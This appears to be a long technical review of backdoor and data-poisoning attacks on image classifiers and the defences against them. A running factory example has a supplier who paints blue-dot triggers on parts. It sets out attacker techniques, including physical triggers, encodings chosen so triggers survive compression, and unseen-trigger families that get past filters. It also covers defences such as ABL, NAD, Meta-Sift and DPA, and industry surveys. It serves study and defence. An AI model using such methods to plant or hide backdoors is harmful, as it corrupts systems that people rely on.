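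They also tried four of the early detectors on the networks that had the six more successful objects as triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the networks with dots, 30% with tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with tattoos or a bandana. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean pictures, caught between 11% and 41% of the pictures with a trigger. It blends pictures together, which tended to hide the objects because they are less vivid than a digital pattern. Spectral signatures found 41–45% of the poisoned training pictures, but removing these lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering found 41–54% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged more than half of the clean ones.

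Wenger and colleagues explain the last two failures by noting that pictures with and without the object activated many of the same neurons, perhaps because the networks had already learned to recognize such objects from ordinary photographs. The poison rate may also have contributed. Both methods assume that poisoned pictures are a minority of the class, but the target person had about 43 clean training pictures and roughly 140 poisoned ones, so about three quarters of the class was poisoned. Neural Cleanse and STRIP do not depend on that assumption, so their failures are better evidence that physical triggers are hard to detect.

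*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a detector for triggers that are natural objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. When tested on a compromised face network, the detector included the real trigger among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### What compression, resizing and augmentation remove

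A company's software may resize a photograph before passing it to a network, and formats such as JPEG discard fine detail to save space. Both steps can erase an invisible trigger. For example, if a trigger makes one pixel eight steps brighter and the next eight steps darker, the two changes cancel out when the software halves the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels. Sunglasses used as a trigger remain visible after resizing because they darken a whole area.

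Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured how much compression damages digital triggers. They resized all images to 64 × 64 pixels and compressed both poisoned and clean ones before training. FTrojan makes small changes to an image's fine detail, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. In the last two columns, the attacker controls how the images are encoded.

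| Attack | ResNet-18, ordinary compression | MobileNetV2, ordinary compression | ResNet-18, attacker's encoding | MobileNetV2, attacker's encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 10.7% | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 13.1% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 16.7% | 98.4% | 96.4% |

The success rate of the clean-label attack Narcissus fell to 17% on German traffic signs. But a company cannot count on compression for protection. It nearly disabled WaNet on one network, but the same compression on another network left the attack working on three quarters of the pictures.

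The attacker can also plan for compression. Many image formats let the sender preserve more detail in some regions than in others. Li and colleagues used this option to protect the regions that carry the trigger, which produced the high figures in the last two columns. They had to encode the clean images with similar settings, or the encoding itself would have become a trigger.

A second attack deliberately used the encoding as the trigger. It preserved more detail in the white squares of an invisible checkerboard than in the black ones, and succeeded close to 100% of the time in the main tests. Recompressing the traffic-sign images as JPEGs reduced the success rate to 89% at the default quality and 73% at a low quality. A coarser checkerboard raised those rates to 96% and 80%, but a simple detector trained on that pattern was also better at spotting it.

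This attacker must encode images sent to the finished model as well as images used in training. A customer who uploads image files could do this, but a supplier whose parts are photographed by the factory's own camera could not. Li and colleagues did not test the attack with cameras.

Wenger and colleagues photographed physical trigger objects, then added blur, compression or noise with software. The sunglasses and bandana often kept working even when the distortion noticeably lowered clean accuracy. With some smaller objects, the attack weakened about as fast as clean accuracy. A company that degraded its pictures enough to stop such a trigger would therefore also make its classifier less accurate.

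Random cropping and flipping made the label-consistent attack's corner trigger almost useless, but such augmentation can also teach a network to recognise a trigger in more positions. Wenger and colleagues flipped, shifted and rotated their training photographs by up to 30°, and the networks still learned the trigger objects. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) uses this effect deliberately, applying physical transformations to the poisoned faces before each round of training.

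### Triggers that the network never saw in training

A company that discovers one trigger might filter out every picture that contains it. Feng and colleagues designed Lilith to get around such a filter. The attacker poisons the training data with one trigger, called the anchor, and later uses a family of other triggers that never appeared in training. The attacker can change the data but doesn't know the victim's network, so he prepares the anchor and the other triggers on a substitute network with different data.

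He first searches for an anchor that moves pictures of all kinds into a small region of feature space, well inside the target class. He then generates variations on the anchor and keeps those whose features stay in that region. Feng and colleagues give a condition under which a variant must work:

2Lρ < γ

Here γ is how far the target class's score exceeds the next-best class's at the centre of the region, and ρ is the distance of the variant's features from that centre. L is the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance. Moving a distance ρ can lower the target's score by at most Lρ and raise a rival's by at most Lρ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Lρ. If γ = 6 and L = 1, the network still assigns every variant less than 3 from the centre to the target class. The attacker can measure these distances only on a substitute network, and the argument assumes the victim's network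 is similar enough to it.

Feng and colleagues tested five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on five network designs at poison rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. At 0.5%, the unseen triggers succeeded at least 90% of the time in all 25 combinations of dataset and network, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. In the main CIFAR-10 test, with 1% poison, the anchor trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen triggers 97.1%.

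Random variants from within the family's range averaged 75%, while those from outside it averaged 10%, no better than chance. The backdoor therefore responds only to triggers that affect the network's features in similar ways, even if they look different to a person.

The family of triggers also still worked after JPEG compression, resizing, added noise, brightness changes and partial covering of the image. These were all digital tests with digital triggers. They show that blocking one known pattern may leave the backdoor usable, but they don't show that a supplier could replace the blue dot with any other mark.

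### Filling in suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, propose a defence called TRIM that makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or position. It needs no training data, trusted images or access to the weights, only the classifier's answers. When a picture arrives, TRIM proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions with an image segmentation model, and set aside any region that covers more than a quarter of it, which is probably the main object or the background.
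2. Fill in each remaining region, one at a time, with plausible content. For large pictures, an image generator does this.
3. Ask the classifier about each altered version, and flag the region if the answer changes.
4. Fill in all flagged regions of the original at once, and use the classifier's answer for that picture.

TRIM also remembers the features of regions it has checked, so it can skip similar ones later.

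Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the ImageNet-10 attacks had worked only 10% of the time without any defence. Excluding that attack, the success rate fell from 95.5% to 4.8%. The tests used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, and the attack labelled "Physical" was a simulation, so the results don't show whether the defence works against real objects.

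Input-aware triggers were the hardest for TRIM, which lowered their success rate from 98.1% to 16.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test reflections or WaNet, which warps the whole picture and so leaves no separate region to fill in. TRIM can also miss a trigger when a second one keeps the classifier's output unchanged, although in a test with two triggers the success rate fell to 3.5%.

The image generator took 5.87 seconds to fill in one region on a powerful graphics card. The paper also reports about seven seconds for a whole picture with some 50 regions, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Even at seven seconds per picture, checking 10,000 parts would take the factory more than 19 hours. Faster tools take about 0.02 seconds per step, but the ImageNet-10 results come from the slower tools. After 1,000 pictures, TRIM's memory had reduced the share of regions that needed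 filling in to 28%.

TRIM could also cause the factory to pass cracked parts. A crack is often a small region of the picture, and if filling it in changed the classifier's output from "cracked" to "sound", TRIM would treat the crack as a trigger and remove it.

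## Training on suspect data and repairing trained models, 2019–2026

A defence can work without finding every poisoned image. Spectral signatures disabled a backdoor even when some poisoned images stayed in the training data, and the repair step of Neural Cleanse didn't look for any. Researchers have since developed training procedures that limit what a network learns from poisoned images, and better ways to repair networks already trained on them.

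### Images that the network learns too fast

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues considered a company that controls its own training but doesn't know which images are poisoned, or how many. They ran nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the images. With six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data, while the loss on clean images was still falling slowly. If an attacker used a blue dot as the trigger in a factory's training images, the factory's network should learn it just as fast. The network also learned the stronger attacks faster. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who made the trigger harder to learn would weaken the attack or have to poison more images.

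The company could simply delete the images with the lowest loss, but some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. If training continues beyond about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning, or ABL, therefore widens the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces each image's ordinary loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

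where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign turns negative, so training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 0.61, and this rule keeps most clean images from going far beyond that. The loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it tends to fall below the threshold anyway.

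The program then puts the 1% of images with the lowest loss in a set B and the rest in a set C. For the other 80 passes, it minimises

(average loss on C) − (average loss on B)

Because of the minus sign, training now raises the loss on B. If B consists mostly of dotted pictures labelled "sound", the network has to stop predicting "sound" when it detects the dot. The dotted pictures left in C still train it to predict "sound", but they have much less influence. Both terms are averages and C is 99 times as large as B, so each image in B counts 99 times as much as an image in C.

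Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended networks. Some of this improvement may come from random cropping and similar augmentation, which Li and colleagues used with every defence but not with the undefended networks, because it weakens triggers.

In ABL's worst result, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time. Blended triggers still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10, 25% on German traffic signs and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. Li and colleagues suspect that ordinary photographs contain similar patterns, which would make the poison harder to isolate.

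The method also lowers accuracy when the training data is clean, because it still unlearns 1% of the images. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 96.4% on the traffic signs.

Setting aside 1% of the images held attack success rates to between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested, even when half of the training set was poisoned. At a 70% poison rate, two of the four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. ABL also assumes that B is much smaller than the poisoned share, which may not hold at low poison rates. The factory's supplier altered 1,000 of 100,000 pictures, exactly as many as B would hold. For every dotted picture that the ranking missed, B would include a clean one, which the network would then unlearn. The factory could choose a smaller B, but it doesn't know the poison rate.

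### Using control over training

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) describes control over training as the defender's "home field" advantage and introduces confusion training, which uses this control to make poisoned images stand out. As *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) explains, the defender trains a network on the suspect data together with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt the link between ordinary features and classes, but the link between the trigger and the target class survives because these batches contain no trigger. If the network still predicts the label an image was given, the image is probably poisoned. At the factory, such a network would no longer distinguish a crack from a scratch but would still label dotted parts "sound".

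Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, proposed that the defender plant a second backdoor to override the attacker's. They call this method proactive defensive backdoor (PDB).

For example, the factory could add a bright frame to some of its training pictures and move their labels one place along its list of ten classes. If "dented" follows "cracked" on the list, a framed picture of a cracked part gets the label "dented". The network learns to give the true class for pictures without a frame and the next class for pictures with one. Once the network is in use, the factory's software frames every incoming picture and moves the network's answer back one place.

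A cracked part with a blue dot now carries two triggers, the dot and the frame. If the frame has the stronger effect, the network outputs "dented", which the software correctly changes to "cracked". If the dot has the stronger effect, the network outputs "sound", which the software changes to the class before "sound" on the list. This may be wrong, but it is no longer the result the supplier wanted. The supplier also can't design a dot to override the frame without knowing what the frame looks like.

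The factory should use trusted pictures for this. If it added a frame to a dotted picture falsely labelled "sound" and shifted that label, the network would learn to base its output on the dot in framed pictures too.

ABL, confusion training and PDB all assume that the defender controls training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* calls this a stronger defender. A company that outsources its training or downloads a finished network doesn't have that control.

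*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also uses the fact that backdoors tend to form early in training. Its method, Trapping and Removing, adds a side branch to the network as a decoy, giving the backdoor an easy path to form. The defender later removes the branch. The method needs no extra clean data and is meant for both fine-tuning and training from scratch.

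### A fine-tuned copy as teacher

Fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean pictures can leave the backdoor largely intact. The researchers behind ABL had earlier found a way to get more out of the same pictures. In Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use two copies of the network:

1. Fine-tune one copy on a small set of clean pictures. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
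2. Fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the same pictures. Its loss includes the usual penalty for wrong answers and a second penalty for responding to different parts of a picture than the teacher does.
3. Use the student as the repaired network.

The second penalty compares attention maps. A convolutional layer produces many grids of numbers, each showing how strongly one local pattern appears at each position. The program squares these numbers and adds them up across the grids, which gives one map of where the layer responds most. If A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps for a layer, the penalty is

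‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, leaving only the pattern. For example, if a map has two positions, the middle of a metal part and its edge, the teacher's values might be 9 and 1, and the student's 9 and 9. After scaling, they become (0.99, 0.11) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 0.66 apart. Training reduces this distance by making the student respond less at the edge relative to the middle. The program sums the penalties from several layers and multiplies the total by β, which sets how much they count in training.

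Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data for the repair. NAD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.0% after fine-pruning. It also lowered average accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-pruning may have done badly because the test network had few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so many of them probably served both the backdoor and ordinary recognition.

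The student's large improvement is surprising because the teacher was only a fine-tuned copy and probably still responded to some triggers. Li and colleagues think that matching the maps aligns neurons that respond to the trigger with those that respond to ordinary features. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned β separately for each attack. A company can't do this because it doesn't know the attack or its trigger.

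Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD leaves a "non-negligible" attack success rate, and they propose also matching the relations between attention maps from different layers. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) says that methods with a separate erasing stage still produce networks that are much less accurate on ordinary images than a clean network.

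*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, which searches for changes to clean images that make the network fail and trains the network to resist them. It worked in the paper's tests with as few as 100 clean images.

### How clean a reference set has to be

NAD, I-BAU and several earlier defences depend on a clean reference set. *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences, each with a fully clean set and with a slightly poisoned one. Zeng and Pan had also devised Narcissus, the faint clean-label backdoor.

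| Defence | Measure | Poisoned images in the set | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored networks | Detection score, where guessing gives 50% | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, used for repair | Attack success rate | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
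| MW-Net, which reduces the effect of wrong labels | Clean accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison in the set. In these tests, only I-BAU's set contained less than 1% poison. Two others contained exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse's contained 3% and MW-Net's 20%.

Even so, a small amount of contamination can do a lot of damage. Eight poisoned pictures made I-BAU nearly useless on traffic signs, and a random reference set of 1,000 pictures from the factory's poisoned data would contain about ten.

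An obvious precaution is to have people check the images. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each for a different attack, and poisoned 10% of the images in each set. A different group of three annotators inspected each set. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and correctly labelled.

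In the study that Han and colleagues cited in their work on SAGE, the annotators missed 8.3% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, and an average of 10.8% for the ten attacks that changed both images and labels. For the five attacks that changed only images, they missed more than 86%. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images as poisoned. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did little better than chance on the image-only attacks.

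At these average rates, if an image-only attack had poisoned 100 of 1,000 images, the annotators would keep about 86 poisoned and 818 clean ones. The share of poison would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. If the attack also changed labels, about 11 poisoned images would remain among 829, or 1.3%, which is still a higher share than I-BAU could handle.

The annotators judged 32 × 32-pixel images from a single dataset. Inspectors at the factory would have larger photographs and would know what a metal part should look like, so their results could differ. Zeng and colleagues leave the effects of image resolution and subject matter to later work.

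Existing software was no more dependable. Zeng and colleagues adapted five methods to choose 1,000 probably clean images, and each did worse than random selection against some attacks. One method kept images with a high loss early in training, on the principle behind ABL. This backfires when the attack assigns random wrong labels, because the network learns mislabelled images slowly if they share no trigger. When 20% of the labels were wrong, about 90% of the images it chose were mislabelled.

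Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to divide the data. Suppose the factory trains a network only on pictures without a dot. This network recognises the cracks in the supplier's dotted pictures and has a high loss on their false label, "sound". If instead it trains on a random half of the data, both halves contain dotted pictures, and the network has a low loss on those in the other half. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the training part B that produces the highest loss on everything left out:

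maximise over B: the loss of θ*(B) on the images outside B, where θ*(B) is the θ that minimises the loss on B

This is a two-level optimisation problem like the one Biggio and colleagues solved for a single poisoned image, except that the defender does the optimising instead of the attacker. The subset B must contain at least half of the data because the method assumes that poison is a minority in every class.

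Meta-Sift gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part, because trying every possible split would take too long. It trains the classifier to reduce Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, and adjusts the weights to increase Σ (1 − wᵢ)ℓᵢ. A small second network calculates each weight from the image's loss, so the program doesn't have to adjust tens of thousands of weights separately.

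After one ordinary pass over the data, the program makes a second pass, updating the classifier and the weight network in turn. It does this five times from different random starting points. Each pair then scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred version of every image, because clean images tend to keep high weights after such changes. The program averages the scores and selects the highest-scoring images in each class.

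Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 in each of 12 attack settings, and none were poisoned, even when 40% of the images in the attacked classes were. It also selected only clean images from datasets of traffic signs and faces and from three small subsets of ImageNet. At 50% poison, the assumption no longer held, and the selection contained between a quarter and two thirds as much poison as a random one.

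Zeng and colleagues then ran I-BAU with the selected images. On traffic signs with a BadNets trigger, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 10.7%, slightly better than the 12.6% with a randomly chosen clean set. The rate was still 96.6% with a set drawn at random from the poisoned data.

It is less clear why Meta-Sift works against Narcissus. The Narcissus trigger exaggerates the features of the target class, so a network trained on clean data should have a low loss on pictures that contain it. Zeng and colleagues report that Meta-Sift can select fewer clean images when an attack changes the pictures but not their labels. On traffic signs with Narcissus, its precision stayed high up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. That is enough for a reference set but not enough to train a good classifier.

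They also tested two attackers who knew the method and added noise to their poisoned images to raise the weights. Neither got any poison into the 1,000 selected images. But the noise cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so these tests give little evidence about a disguised clean-label attack that still works.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi proved a limit on what the attacker can do without needing a reference set. Unlike Steinhardt and colleagues' earlier certificate, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) works with neural networks and gives a separate guarantee for each picture they classify.

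The company splits its training data into k parts, trains one network on each part, and has all k networks vote on each new image. It assigns images to parts using a hash, a fixed rule that turns an image into a whole number. Levine and Feizi summed each image's pixel values, divided the sum by k, and used the remainder to choose the part. An image's part therefore depends only on that image. If the company instead assigned images to parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the start of the list could shift all the others into different parts.

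Training must also give the same network every time it uses the same images, so the company sorts the images in each part and fixes the random settings. One inserted image can then affect only one network. At worst, that network takes its vote from the leading class and gives it to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has n_A votes and a rival has n_B, the result cannot change as long as the attacker inserts or deletes at most

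r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − s) / 2⌋

images. The brackets mean rounding down, and s is 0 if the leader wins a tie with that rival and 1 if it loses. With several rivals, the smallest r applies.

Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture, with 150 votes for "cracked", 60 for "sound" and 40 for other defects. If 45 inserted images each turn a "cracked" vote into a "sound" vote, the two classes tie at 105. DPA settles ties in favour of the class listed first. If that is "cracked", it still wins, and the guarantee covers 45 images. If "sound" is listed first, 45 images could change the result, so the guarantee covers only 44, which would leave "cracked" ahead by 106 votes to 104.

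Replacing an image can count as two changes. When an attacker paints a dot on an image, its pixel values change and the hash may move it to another part. One network then loses the original and another gains the altered version, so both votes may change. In this example, the guarantee covers 22 replaced images however ties are broken. Changing only a label counts as one change with this hash, because the image stays in the same part.

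The factory can work out the guarantee without the clean data. If its networks vote 150 to 60 for "cracked", and "cracked" wins ties, then inserting or deleting up to 45 images in its training set would not change the answer. The clean set would therefore give the same answer, provided that the attacker made no more than 45 such changes.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same reasoning covers backdoors. If a picture contains a dot, the vote is guaranteed to match what networks trained on clean data would have given for the same picture, though that answer could still be wrong.

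Large guarantees require many networks, but each network then learns from fewer pictures. Levine and Feizi reported the median guarantee, which is the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test pictures are provably still classified correctly. The training times in the table are totals for all the networks on one graphics processor, although a company could train them in parallel.

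| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
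| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The method loses a moderate amount of accuracy on the digits. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks reach about 95%, the vote of 50 networks is right 70% of the time, and the median guarantee covers nine of the 50,000 training images. Using 250 networks lowered both figures because each network became so inaccurate that the votes were closer. The company also has to run every new picture through all the networks.

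The factory's supplier replaced 1,000 pictures, which counts as 2,000 changes. DPA's guarantee covers at most half as many changes as there are networks, so the factory would need at least 4,000 networks, each trained on about 25 pictures, and they would all have to agree. With fewer networks, DPA couldn't guarantee stopping an attack of that size, but it might still stop a real one, since the guarantee assumes that every poisoned picture flips a different network's vote.

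Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), improves the guarantees by using each image to train several networks. Much larger gains may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient learning algorithm.

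The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every network can then learn features from all the images, and only the labels need splitting among them. With this version of DPA, Levine and Feizi achieved 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 networks, and the classifications of at least half of the test images provably withstood 392 changed labels. The method would suit a factory that trusts its photographs but not its labelling contractor, though it wouldn't protect against the supplier, who also paints dots on the parts.

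## What companies report about access to their training data, 2020–2026

A guarantee that covers up to 45 inserted images is useful only if an attacker cannot insert more than that. Researchers choose how much of the training data the attacker controls in an experiment, but in practice this depends on how companies collect, label and store their data. Researchers have therefore had to ask companies about these practices.

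### Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). At each, they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They went through a list of attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model without the owner's consent) and four chose backdoors, which were listed separately from poisoning.

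The answers in the paper's table add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations surveyed, although each could choose only one attack. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. Poisoning would still be the most common answer if the duplicate were removed.

Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst considered attacks on machine learning futuristic and worried more about malware and fraudulent e-mails.

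Poisoning was therefore the choice of a group that mostly knew little about it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have influenced the answers, and one financial company mentioned Tay. The question was also about harm rather than likelihood, so a factory could truthfully name poisoning as its worst threat even if nobody outside could tamper with its images.

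### Attacks that practitioners had experienced

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then read their descriptions:

- Five described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
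- Four described other attacks, such as the theft of computing power.
- Nine gave no description or one too vague to classify.

Even the five cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. One of the two poisoning reports had almost no detail. In the other, staff at a partner firm who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is an example of poisoning through a labelling contractor, but the participant did not mention images.

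Two of the survey's 139 participants (1.4%) reported an attack. This figure is not a rate for computer vision, because only about eight participants (5.7%) worked for organisations in that field. The survey may also understate how often companies experience attacks, because about 35 participants were academics without industry experience.

The participants were more worried about poisoning than one might infer from these numbers. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked about the most pressing security challenges. Participants mentioned poisoning seven times, more often than evasion or model stealing but far less often than ordinary security and data protection. The researchers also described a fictitious attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Some participants rated it highly relevant, although the participants as a group rated it below the real attacks.

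People who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data (14 replies). In eight replies, people doubted that anyone would want to attack.

### Who could reach the data in 2023

The next survey included direct questions about access. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues put 43 questions to 271 people who worked with machine-learning models or data. Participants with several projects chose one to answer about, so the results describe projects rather than whole companies.

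| Answer | Share of all 271 participants |
|---|---|
| Third parties could not access the training data | 71.6% |
| Third parties could access the training data | 6.6% |
| Third parties could access the training data and also submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |
| The project fine-tuned a third-party model | 48.1% |
| The project used no third-party model | 24.3% |

These shares include people who left questions blank. Among the roughly 203 who answered all four questions about access, the 4.7% becomes about 6%.

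Grosse and colleagues describe the 6.6% as having publicly accessible data, but the answer on the form was "Accessible to 3rd party", which could also mean that the company shared its data with one contractor.

The 4.7% of companies gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack needs. But a physical trigger makes it easier for an attacker to reach the inputs. The factory's dishonest supplier, for example, can deliver a part with a blue dot and never query the model himself, because the factory photographs the part and gives the model the image.

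The 71.6% seems to combine two answers offered on the form, "under access control" and "not accessible at all". The percentages in a further analysis of participants with inaccessible data fit a group of 121 people (57 of 121 is 47.1%, for example, and 11 of 121 is 9.1%), but 71.6% of 271 is 194 people. The other 73 probably had data under access control, which an employee or a labelling contractor with a password might still alter.

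Of the smaller group, 47.1% used no training data from public sources. About 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and a tenth of the group took more than three quarters. An attacker who cannot access a company's finished dataset may still be able to change a public image before the company collects it.

### How much data the published attacks alter

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the attack papers Cinà and colleagues reviewed. They treated the share of training data from public sources as the share an attacker might alter. The first column of papers covers availability attacks, and the last column again gives shares of all 271 participants.

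| Share of training data | Availability papers altering this share | Backdoor papers altering this share | Participants with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% (estimate) |

Another 20.7% of the participants did not answer this question. With them included, the last column adds up to more than 100%, because the estimates are upper limits.

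Most of the papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the data, which at the factory would be 10,000 to 30,000 images. Grosse and colleagues conclude that this range was the least common in practice. Their form may have contributed to that result, because its choices jumped from 10–15% to 25–50%, which left no correct answer for a participant who took 20% of the data from public sources.

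A bigger difficulty is that one attacker usually controls only part of a dataset's public data. A company that collects 60% of its images from the web takes them from many sites, and an attacker may own only a few of those. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of the models, but their estimate assumes that an attacker could alter all the public data. The true figure is probably much lower, which makes the high poison rates in the papers look even less realistic.

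The research figures in the comparison are also coarse. Cinà and colleagues grouped attacks by whether they altered up to 10% of the data, up to 30%, or more, so a paper in the middle group might have altered only 11%. Many attacks need far less. Gradient matching on ImageNet and the Narcissus backdoor both worked with 0.05% of the data poisoned, which would be 50 pictures at the factory. The objection applies better to the physical triggers that Wenger and colleagues tested, because their main results came from training sets with a quarter of the photographs poisoned.

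Companies are more often exposed to poisoning through third-party models than through third-party access to their data. Nearly half of the participants fine-tuned third-party models, while 12 of the 32 papers on backdoors studied fine-tuning. In Microsoft's interviews three years earlier, no organisation chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain as its worst threat.

### Who answered

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups, including one for machine-learning security. Participants were unpaid, and many took part because the topic interested them. About 77% worked for companies with headquarters in North America or Europe. The researchers calculate a margin of error of around six percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample and does not account for how volunteers differ from people who ignored the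 invitation.

The sample also included companies outside computer vision. About 15.5% of the companies were in healthcare, 13.7% in cybersecurity and 9.2% in the car industry or its suppliers. More than half of all participants said their model's input had between 10 and 1,000 features. Even a tiny colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 features, so most of these projects probably did not use ordinary photographs. Companies that do use them might rely more on web images or might take all their own photographs, as the factory does, but the survey does not show which is more common.

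It found that people with more experience of AI, and companies with more mature AI projects, tended to use less public data. Both correlations were weak, at −0.23 and −0.24. Knowledge of security had no statistically significant connection with who could access the data.

### Newer surveys and a vendor's 26%

Two newer independent studies do not update these figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on consultations with 42 risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026. It covers how they track incidents, not who can alter their training data. The user study in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) included people from several companies, but its researchers consider the group too small to represent industry.

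IO, which sells software for managing security and privacy compliance, reported a much higher figure. In its 2025 survey of 3,001 security managers, 26% of organisations in Britain and the United States had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" within a year. Infosecurity Magazine covered the result under the headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

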